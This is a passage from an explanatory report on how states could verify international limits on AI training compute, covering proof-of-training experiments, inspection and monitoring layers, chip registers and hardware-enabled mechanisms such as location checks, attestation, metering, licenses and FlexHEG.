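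For the main experiments, the researchers trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run had 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three models from the Pythia series, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, because its makers had published the exact order of the training data. The jump was clearer in larger models, though it seemed to weaken toward the end of training. When the verifier sampled 1 percent of the data, the new tests used 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, not counting any intervals that had to be repeated.

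Choi and colleagues then tried to cheat the tests. When they spliced two training runs together and presented them as one, the model's memory of the earlier data broke off at the splice. When they filled a gap with artificial checkpoints, the loss looked normal but the jumps were missing. The tests could also detect skipping as little as 5 percent of the data they claimed to have used.

Secretly added data was harder to catch, because a verifier cannot test whether a model has memorized text the verifier has never seen. In one experiment the researchers added 50 percent more web text to one segment of the run, and in another they added 5 percent of computer code. The memorization test detected neither. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and the discrepancy was obvious when the researchers repeated it. They concede that modest additions to a few segments would escape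 detection. That is a serious weakness if an agreement bans particular data, such as texts on building weapons, but it matters less for a FLOP limit. To exceed the limit tenfold inside a declared run, A would have to add data to almost every segment, and B could expect to catch it by repeating a few randomly chosen segments.

The protocol has practical drawbacks too. B needs access to A's data, code and weights, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The experiments were also tiny. The GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP by the rule of thumb above, roughly one fifteen-millionth of A and B's limit.

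A proof of this type can show how A trained the model it chose to present, but even a perfect proof cannot show that A trained no others. In Shavit's scheme, B can learn about any other model only from the chip snapshots, so the scheme needs both the snapshots and the proof.

### What has become of the assumptions

By late 2026 the proofs have improved considerably. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for scientists who want to show that they trained a model as they claim. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1 percent of the updates. By the same sampling formula, if 300 updates are dishonest, this catches at least one with a probability of about 95 percent. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and it reliably detected added data, which the 2023 memorization test could not.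 With the system, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long.

For speed, the system relies on a small program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and the check works only if the trainer cannot forge that program's output. That assumption seems reasonable for a public ranking of academic models, but B would be unwise to make it about A's intelligence service. A version built on a stricter cryptographic method would not need the assumption, but it would be slower.

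Chips can produce different results from the same computation, and this problem now has a partial solution as well. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose it in *OVIG*, for companies that hire someone else to adapt a model. They repeated honest training on ten GPUs, the usual AI chips, measured how much the calculated changes to the weights differed, and used those differences to set the tolerance. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and the checks added 14.3 percent to the computation. When they reused a tolerance under changed conditions, it wrongly rejected an average of 0.055 percent of honest intervals and 1.1 percent in the worst case.

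These small error rates add up over a large sample. If B repeats 300 intervals of entirely honest work, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 15 percent at the average rate and 96 percent at the worst rate. A treaty would therefore need a procedure for rechecking alarms before anyone made an accusation. Su and colleagues also rely on the provider losing a deposit if it is caught, which would hardly deter a state that expected a military advantage. Their proposal does not protect the privacy of the data when a dispute arises.

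Shavit's doubts about zero-knowledge proofs still hold for complete training runs. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the full process would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and instead prove how well the finished model scores on sequences of text. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds, and checking a proof took less than half a second. The computation needed does not depend on how long training lasted, because the proof does not cover training. B could use such a proof to confirm a claim about what A's model can do, but not to count the FLOP used to train it.

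Published feasibility ratings reflect this uneven progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated the feasibility of keeping registers of transcripts as high and thought data centers could start doing so in less than a year. They rated the feasibility of repeating parts of the declared work as medium and estimated that it would take one to five years to develop. They thought the main obstacle was the neutral computing site that Shavit had suggested, which they called "a tall order" because both sides would have to believe that it would not leak some of their most sensitive information. In April 2026 Ansari placed proof-of-training in the category "requires R&D", the second lowest of four, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The systems of Su and colleagues and of Liu and Sharma appeared after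 that, so the description is now out of date for small models and cooperative users, though it still seems right for a frontier training run in a hostile state.

The assumption about firmware has fared worse. Ansari gives the same rating to chip features that could resist a hostile state, and some researchers now prefer not to depend on the chip at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes recording the traffic into and out of a data center.

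Chip manufacturing is still concentrated, so counting chips remains possible. Ansari warns that this may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry and experts disagree about how far behind it is.

Training has also become less concentrated. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Distributed training harms Shavit's scheme less than it harms methods that look for big buildings, because B samples chips from a register, and a registered chip keeps its snapshots wherever it is. It becomes a serious problem if A can assemble a run from chips that nobody registered because they were too small or too scattered. That will get easier if dangerous models need less compute.

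The proposal's most outdated assumption is that a run is one large computation on data fixed in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts, known as rollouts, are the training data. Because they do not exist until the model produces them, A cannot derive its starting weights and data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Choi and colleagues could accommodate data that arrived in large batches, but they stated in 2023 that their protocol did not cover reinforcement learning.

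Producing rollouts is also inference. If the rollouts come from a model that A has declared, a snapshot will show that model's weights whether the chip was answering customers or generating material for a secret training run. The snapshots would stop matching A's declarations only when A loaded the updated weights onto chips that B might sample. B therefore has to account for inference as well as training. According to a forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, keeping developers from spending more than 5 percent of their compute on secret rollouts would require proof of how they used the other 95 percent. B could not get that proof from snapshots of a few hundred chips.

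## What did later reports by think tanks and universities add?

Shavit had proposed a single scheme in which chip snapshots, training transcripts and supervision of chip factories all depended on one another. From 2024 onward, researchers treated finding hidden chips, accounting for known ones and checking declared training runs as separate tasks, each with several possible methods. This let them assess which tasks states could already carry out, and they reached different conclusions.

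### Ten methods and the access they require

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation B would need from A. Five, which the paper calls national technical means, need no permission from A: remote sensing by satellite or aircraft, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. (Arms control specialists would not usually include whistleblowers in that category.) Three more depend on A admitting inspectors to its data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two, tracking where chips are and having them report forbidden uses, depend on manufacturers building the necessary features into the chips.

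Energy monitoring shows how far B could get on its own. A data center with 10,000 of the chips in the first section's example draws about 10 megawatts, or roughly one kilowatt per chip. If B saw it draw that much for 300 days, B could work out that the chips might have performed about 10^26 operations, which is the limit. But, as with the tracking that OpenAI's leaders had suggested, B would not know what the chips had been computing. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse readings may reveal only large violations. A could also disguise the consumption, for example by putting the data center inside a power plant. Satellites with infrared cameras can look for the heat that chips give off, but A could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water.

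Inspectors inside the building would learn more, because they could compare the chips' serial numbers with A's inventory, much as American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under New START, which allowed 18 inspections a year. But they couldn't tell from a serial number what a chip has computed. Wasil and colleagues point out that inspectors would probably need chips that log their activity to detect a forbidden training run. Using inspections to verify a FLOP limit would therefore largely depend on changing the chips, because those already in use lack the necessary features.

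Wasil and colleagues hoped that combining methods would cover the gaps in each. That seems reasonable, but B cannot tell from a list of methods whether its chosen combination would miss some form of cheating.

### Four things B has to establish

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues provided a way to tell. They started from the conclusion B wants to reach, that A has not used large amounts of compute in a forbidden way. Adapting a framework from the IAEA, they divided this into two goals: A's declared uses must comply with the rules, and A must have no large undeclared uses. Each goal has two parts, so B must establish four things, one more than in the simplified version in the first section.

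Suppose A declares 100,000 chips. It reports that it used them for one training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP for part of the year and to answer customers' questions for the rest.

B must first confirm that these declarations are accurate. A might understate the amount of training data or present a model from a different run. The methods of Jia, Choi and their colleagues address this for training. B also has to check declared inference and declared non-AI work, since A could report a secret training run as a weather simulation.

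Next, B must establish that the declared work complies with the agreement. A could report everything honestly and still be in breach, hoping that nobody notices. If the agreement sets a FLOP limit, B only needs to trust the reported figure of 6 × 10^25 and see that it is below the limit of 10^26. This step is much harder if the agreement requires models to pass safety tests or bars training on certain biological data.

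B must also establish that A's declared chips did no other large-scale work. In a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours. At the speeds in the first section's example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 8 percent, so to rule out such a run B has to account for more than 92 percent of the chips' time. If A had a million chips, B would have to account for more than 99.2 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that devices outside the chips can measure what the chips are doing only within a margin of error. A fixed limit therefore becomes harder to verify as A acquires more chips, even if A declares them all.

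Finally, B must establish that A has no undeclared clusters. A could hide one in a closed-off part of a declared data center, build one elsewhere, or combine chips from many small sites.

If B is satisfied on all four points, A cannot have broken the rule on a large scale unless it did half of a forbidden run on declared chips and half on hidden ones, keeping each half too small for the relevant check to catch. Baker and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by using each check to look for violations half as large as the one B wants to rule out.

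The same framework helps compare agreements. If A and B had agreed to cap the number of chips each could own, B would only have to look for undeclared clusters, because it wouldn't matter what the chips were doing. Many other rules need nearly the same checks as one another. Whether a treaty halts development above some level of risk, restricts military models or requires states to share their best model, B has to find out which models, data and code A has used.

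### Six layers

Baker and colleagues then grouped more than 20 methods into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that could deal with all four tasks by itself if it worked fully. B could use several layers at once so that one would catch what another missed.

| Layer | What B would rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records that the chips sign and A cannot secretly alter | A may control or tamper with the chips |
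| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, plus repetition of some declared work | Imprecise, and probably needs a separate computing site that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who choose to report a violation | A may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Employees who contradict one another or lie badly | Some people lie well |
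| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers depend on how hard it is to keep a large group of people quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. A secret data center would also involve builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. Baker and colleagues propose that B's representatives regularly meet A's AI staff in person, so that A cannot simply cut off their communications. An employee could also read the parts of A's declaration that concern his or her own work, on a computer whose screen neither government can see. B would then know that someone who could recognize a false figure had read those parts, and A would know that B had not read its code.

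Whistleblowing has worked in business. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who revealed in 2016 that Merrill Lynch, an American brokerage, had been misusing customers' money. The case led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. However, someone who exposes a secret military program risks much more than a banker does, and a reward would do little to help an informant who is imprisoned. Baker and colleagues say the effectiveness of all three personnel layers is unclear. They also expect AI to do some of the work of building AI, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

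They call the six layers "largely independent", which is probably an overstatement. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and human intelligence sources all at once. Network taps and analog sensors both depend on trusted hardware to analyze what they collect. How independent the layers are matters a great deal to B's chances. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time if they were independent, but 25 percent of the time if they amounted to only two independent layers.

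Baker and colleagues do not include satellite images in their layers. They list remote sensing, which Wasil and colleagues had presented as part of a valuable starting point, among 15 supplementary methods that they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade even when done well. They still see some value in forcing A to evade these methods. For example, A could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but it might then have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees could become informants.

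The personnel layers would need relatively little preparation, but the technical layers will probably be possible to evade until engineers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. These include detecting code written to fool a verifier who repeats part of a run, and building small computing clusters that both sides can guard. As of early 2025, most of the listed problems were receiving little or no work. Several security experts interviewed for the study said the threats it considered were unusual. They usually assume that somebody in the chain is honest, but here the chip designer, the manufacturer, the data center's owner and its users might all be deceiving B on a government's orders.

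Baker and colleagues say that states might have to replace existing chips if the chips' security features had flaws that nobody could repair. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost roughly $120 billion. One study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data center chips in 2023. External devices would avoid this expense, but B might need one for every chip, so millions in total. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

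### What could be ready, and when

In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart had been more willing to give dates. They considered three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that safety tests of a model are genuine. Their estimates for individual methods vary widely.

| Method | When it could be ready | Main condition or difficulty |
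|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | At once | Access to data centers |
| Registers of training transcripts | Less than a year | Data centers must keep the records |
| A secure monitoring processor beside each existing chip | Less than two years to design and test one version | Installation comes afterward |
| Repeating part of the declared work | One to five years | A computing site that both sides trust |
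| Training AI systems to refuse to help violate agreements | A few years, for the systems of 2024 | May be extremely difficult with more capable systems |

Scher and Thiergart also favored a method that requires no access to A's code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mainly need to send out text. B could therefore let A connect 128 chips to one another at high speed, but allow only a very slow connection to anything outside the group. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would have to check that nobody added a cable.

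Some invented figures show the appeal and the risk. A connection carrying one megabyte a second could transmit about 250,000 tokens of text each second. Sending one full set of updates for a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would take about 39 hours. But if A's engineers learned to compress the updates a hundredfold, it would take 23 minutes, which is less than the 38 minutes between exchanges of results in the INTELLECT-1 run. Scher and Thiergart name progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties for verification.

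Another possibility is to let A have only chips that cannot train models. By March 2026, when MIRI published its summary of the report, several companies were selling chips specialized for inference. MIRI thought these chips would probably handle the first phase of training inefficiently or not at all, but that a determined state might still manage to use them for it. For verification, manufacturers would have to design chips that make training impossible, and commercial customers have little reason to ask for that.

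Scher and Thiergart concluded that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if the need arose very soon, because more access can often make up for missing technology. If one state has no reliable device to monitor another's chips, it can ask to station inspectors beside them. Their conclusion therefore depends on governments wanting an agreement enough to open their data centers to inspectors. The vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, and they described verifying a limit on training as difficult.

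*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report of July 2025, reaches a different verdict because it starts from more pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that A could train a large model across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms might rapidly increase what A could do with a given amount of compute. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty might cover even that work. A verification plan that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones.

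The team then rated several kinds of agreement. They judged that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal, and also agreements to share chips or knowledge if the giver could tolerate the risk of misuse. They judged that rules on what data centers compute, which include A and B's limit, could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort. That work would include installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and building a separate data center that both sides had verified. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain only partly verifiable even then, since no army wants to show a rival how its weapons behave. The third main finding of *Verification for International AI Governance* is that research and policy changes made now could reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements.

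The two groups disagree less about existing hardware than their conclusions suggest. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting declared chips immediately, and nothing in the Oxford team's ratings contradicts this. They differ on how to check what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart think that if A were worried enough about AI, it might let B's inspectors make up for missing devices, perhaps even by showing them some code. The Oxford team require a plan that A would accept while running military secrets on the same chips, and the hardware for that does not yet exist. Whether B could verify a training limit today therefore depends mainly on how much A is willing to reveal.

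Estimates for the missing hardware differ even more. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported in June 2025 that some experts expected to reach production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought useful verification between states with such hardware was impossible. The Board suggested starting with a simpler system, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a very capable model, and companies that rent out compute would confirm the notification before giving them access. The Board judged this technically feasible. The system could work well for a private developer renting chips from a large cloud company, but it would not reveal a training run by A's defense ministry on the ministry's own chips.

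These publications are not independent assessments, and where they agree, it is partly because the same few people contributed to them. Ben Harack, who led the Oxford report, took part in the discussion that informed the UN brief, as did Baker, Scher, Brundage and Trager. Scher and Brundage co-wrote the Oxford report, Brundage also co-wrote Baker's, and Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with two of their suggestions.

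On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organizes the IDAIS meetings, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by researchers from China and Western countries. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and regard the three as complementary. These categories appear to include, respectively, inspections and audits, cryptographic records of training runs, and monitoring devices in data centers.

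The paper contributes more to the question of who should develop verification methods than to the list of methods. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could conduct research that both would trust, since one country has little reason to rely on a device that the other's engineers designed alone, however good it is. They present verification as a way to expand cooperation, and say that finding practical arrangements will take further research, testing and discussions with officials and industry. A few months earlier, the Berkeley workshop account had described the Chinese research community on this subject as almost nonexistent. Although one joint paper does not create a community, it shows that some Chinese researchers have begun working on the problem.

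### Which tasks the plans leave out

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), two researchers at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compared the tasks covered by eight plans in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four of the plans were the reports by Wasil, by Baker, by Scher and Thiergart, and by the Oxford team, and the other four were proposals for complete agreements. The paper divides verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. The first task covers three of the four points in Baker and colleagues' framework, and the other two split the remaining point, undeclared clusters.

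Seven of the eight plans include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six include inspections at short notice, and six include satellite surveillance. Only three include repeating part of the declared work, although this is one of the few ways to test whether A's account of a training run is true. Only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Two of the four complete proposals include no method for finding hidden chips.

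The comparison is only a rough guide. For instance, Koopmanschap and Barten do not credit Wasil and colleagues with any on-chip verification, although automatic reporting by chips is one of Wasil and colleagues' ten methods. A plan also gets the same mark for a method whether it devotes a sentence or a chapter to it. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten's main conclusion, that the plans pay more attention to monitored chips than to unmonitored ones, does not depend on a few disputed entries.

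They also asked how small a data center would have to be to stay hidden from B. Above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, a data center needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter container.

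An H100 is about as fast as the chips in the first section's example, so these sizes can be compared with possible limits on training. The four complete proposals would prohibit runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

| Limit on a training run | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Approximate power | How visible the site would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 79 megawatts | Conspicuous, unless A takes trouble to hide it |
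| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 8 megawatts | Slightly below the size that satellites reliably detect |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | 0.8 megawatts | Similar to an ordinary commercial building |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 0.08 megawatts | Small enough for a container |

A and B's limit of 10^26 is therefore close to the point where B can no longer count on finding a secret site from above. A run finished in 90 days would be much easier to spot, because it needs about four times as many chips. The strictest limit would be the hardest to enforce by searching, because breaking it would take so few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they also think a state that tried hard to hide its chips might be able to conceal as many as 100,000.

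There are plenty of chips to hide. Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the others, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. A would need less than 1 percent of these unaccounted-for chips to break the limit within a year.

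They conclude that finding hidden chips is the task most likely to become impossible as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. They do not recommend concentrating research on it, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks. Tracking new chips would also reduce the need to search. If every new chip went straight into a monitored data center, B would have to look for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. It would have fewer to find if governments had started a register several years earlier.

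## Could AI chips report how they are used?

A register of chips would be much easier to keep if the chips could report on themselves. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits what the chip does. Shavit's weight snapshots were an early example. Other proposals range from a location check, which some existing chips could probably perform, to a sealed second processor that monitors everything entering or leaving the chip.

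Two American reports set out many of these ideas in 2024: *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security, and a study by RAND, a research institute. Both dealt largely with export controls, under which the US government decides who may buy advanced chips. In June 2025, a group of papers on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (FlexHEG) described a device that two rival governments might both accept. This is a harder problem because both governments must trust the device, while an export control works if only one does.

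### Location from signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Suppose an American firm has sold chips to a data center in Singapore, and a server in the same city sends a message to one of them and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later. Light can travel 1,500 kilometers in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip must be within 750 kilometers of the server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fiber, which slows light by about a third.

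A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so interference only makes the chip look farther away. The weak point is the chip's key, because anyone who managed to copy it to a computer in Singapore could send prompt, false replies from there.

The check measures only distance. Even a reply within one millisecond places the chip no more precisely than within 150 kilometers of the server. A could move thousands of chips to a secret site inside that radius, and B would learn nothing about what they were computing. B also has to trust that the server is where it is supposed to be, that its clock is accurate, and that the key is still secret. A has less to worry about, as long as the chip sends only the signed number.

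This mechanism is close to existing. Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne, which estimated that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years and considered Nvidia's H100 chip capable of taking part. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, a related Nvidia tool announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

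### Signed statements about what a chip is running

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what that environment is running. On the H100, the manufacturer fuses a key into the chip. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware with a valid signature, and it can then produce a signed report on its state. B could compare a hash in this report with the hash of a program A had declared.

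In principle, A could use this to show that a particular model had produced a particular result on a particular safety test, or that a training run had stayed below the limit, without revealing the model or its data. This would help A prove that it had tested the right model.

Cloud companies already sell attestation to customers who want to hide their data from whoever owns the computers. Under a treaty, the owner would be A, which could use a state laboratory to tamper with the chips. The RAND study found that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's older version for ordinary processors, in one case by manipulating the voltage. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that attestation on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover work spread over several of them, although Nvidia planned to add this.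 A treaty would need that coverage, because a run that breaks A and B's limit in a year needs about 7,900 chips.

### Counting operations

The obvious way to verify a FLOP limit would be to put a meter on every chip. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, power and traffic to other chips. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to alter them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering but the weakest against a hostile owner.

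Petrie, who also worked on FlexHEG, has proposed scattering thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip instead. Each would use fewer than 40,000 transistors and would count down an allowance of computation. Ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Someone trying to cheat would have to defeat many blocks, but no single barrier would protect them all. Ansari doubts that blocks this small have room for defenses against someone who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

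Even a perfect meter would not show B what the chips were used for or which of them worked on the same model. At the speed given in the first section, a chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year. If the meters on 7,900 of A's chips each show that total, the chips may have trained one illegal model together, trained a hundred legal ones, or answered customers' questions all year. The meter is therefore useful only alongside a trustworthy record of the work. As of April 2026, nobody had demonstrated a meter that a hostile owner could not defeat.

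### Licenses that expire

A meter can also enforce a limit if the chip stops when its allowance runs out. In Petrie's design, the chip generates a new random number and sends it to a licensing authority, which returns a signed license. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds to its allowance. Because the random number is different each time, the owner cannot use the same license twice. When the allowance reaches zero, the blocks make the chip useless by disrupting its logic. The RAND study described a milder version called offline licensing, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance.

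Unlike most other mechanisms, licensing would help with hidden chips. Suppose each license covers 3 × 10^21 operations, about three months' work, and the authority renews it only for chips it can locate. If A moved 7,900 freshly licensed chips to a secret site, they would stop after about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in total, a quarter of the limit. To finish an illegal run on one set of licenses, A would have to divert more than 33,000 chips at once. B would not need to find the site, but it would need to be sure A had no unlicensed chips.

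The difficulty is that the authority could shut down A's data centers. Ansari points out that the IAEA, often the model for such schemes, cannot switch off a nuclear plant remotely. One remedy is to require approval from all or most of an agreed group of governments, but nobody has built such a system or settled what should happen when one government fails to respond. Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by license, so companies already know how to sell such licenses, but this does not show that the locks could withstand a state that owns the chips.

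### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG is the most ambitious proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and others, describes sealing an AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read all data and instructions passing in either direction. If sensors detected someone trying to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the private key for signing statements, and the chip could no longer produce valid proofs. The device could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

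The guarantee processor would be a general-purpose computer, so A and B could change what it checked by agreeing on new firmware. It could sign statements about how many operations a training run used and, by recording a hash, which data went into it. It could also help show that the chip did no other significant work. Suppose a chip can perform 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year and its signed records account for 1.25 × 10^22. At most 10^20 operations are missing. If A has 100,000 such chips, the missing operations add up to at most 10^25, a tenth of the limit, so B can rule out an illegal run on them. In Baker and colleagues' framework, the absence of such a run is the third of four things B has to establish, and it is probably the hardest to check by other means.

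*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out requirements for the processor, which must be fast enough for the checks and have its own defenses in case someone gets through the enclosure. It also needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, and ideally signatures that a quantum computer could not forge. In some versions it would encrypt all the data leaving the AI chip, so it would have to keep up with a very fast stream. Ansari notes that nobody had published how much this would slow the AI chip.

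Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version could work, but they expected early versions to compromise on security and thought a high standard of physical protection could take several years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), published the same month, called FlexHEG "conceptual". It recommended working in parallel on offline licensing and on the "fixed set", which allows fast connections only within a chosen group of chips, like the pods Scher and Thiergart favored.

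In August 2026 one commentator on compute verification said that FlexHEG did not seem to have advanced much since the first paper. The published evidence supports this. Ten months after that paper, Ansari still described the framework as at an early design stage and gave it a rating reserved for ideas without a working prototype. Possible components exist, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for security hardware, but nobody seems to have combined them with an AI chip in a sealed enclosure. A team working in private could have got further. The lack of a product is unsurprising, because a year is very little time in chip development, but it is more worrying that there has not been even a crude public demonstration.

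### The April 2026 taxonomy

Ansari's survey covers 20 mechanisms, including several that need no special chips, and gives some of them different ratings for different versions.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location by signal delay, chip registers, attestation on existing commercial hardware |
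| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, proof-of-training, FlexHEG, off-switches, attestation that can withstand a state |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a device | Training runs that need several governments' approval, networking limits built into chips |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Most of those already available suit a government that regulates its own companies. For example, a cloud provider's billing records are useful to a regulator that can demand them, but B has no such power in A. Software can recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody had systematically tested it on users trying to disguise their work. The main exception is on-site inspection, though inspectors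 cannot be everywhere all the time.

Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not hardware tests, and chose the more cautious source where sources disagreed. Some ratings may therefore be too low, particularly for features that chip companies have studied privately. The overall pattern would probably still hold, because the low-rated mechanisms have to keep working when a hostile state controls the chips, and no chip company's customers have required that.

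### How long a new chip feature takes to spread

Engineers can write new firmware in weeks or months and install it on chips already in use. Adding a small processor to a circuit board may take a few months, but changing the silicon itself usually takes more than two years. The simplest location checks and some forms of attestation need only new firmware, while strong metering and Petrie's off-switches require changes to the silicon.

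According to Ansari, *Secure, Governable Chips* estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a full set of on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work started in January 2027, the mechanisms would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the chips would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

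But wide use would not be enough for A and B. Suppose A has a million chips, and 95 percent of them have the new feature by 2034. The other 50,000 are more than six times as many as A needs to break the limit within a year. Older chips are slower, but A could use more of them. B would have to insist that A destroy the old chips, gather them in buildings that inspectors could visit, or accept monitoring devices around them. Replacing them early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

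Waiting is also risky. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated only about as long as it would take to develop and roll out the feature. If the concentration ends first, B will face new chips without the feature as well as old ones.

### Why China would doubt an American chip

Suppose A is China, B is the United States, and both use chips that Nvidia designed. China could suspect that a hidden circuit was sending its secrets abroad, or that the US government could use a license to switch off Chinese data centers in a crisis. Less obviously, if Nvidia held the keys used to sign the attestation reports, it might forge reports for American data centers, or the US government might compel it to. China would then receive validly signed reports of American compliance even though the United States was violating the agreement.

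Washington would have other reasons for doubt, because China would have the chips in its own buildings and could take as long as it liked to take them apart. Ansari expects a state's laboratories to be able to open a chip, probe its circuits and even rewire them with an ion beam, but considers it implausible that they would do this to thousands of chips one by one. A flaw inserted during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it could appear in every chip of that type. Ansari recommends trying to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later, much as the IAEA does, since no chip can be completely tamper-proof.

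Supporters of FlexHEG answer the Chinese objection with open design. Experts from both countries could study every part of an open-source guarantee processor and its firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* separates the processor from the enclosure, partly so that different parties can design and manufacture them. One country could then make the processors and the other could make the enclosures.

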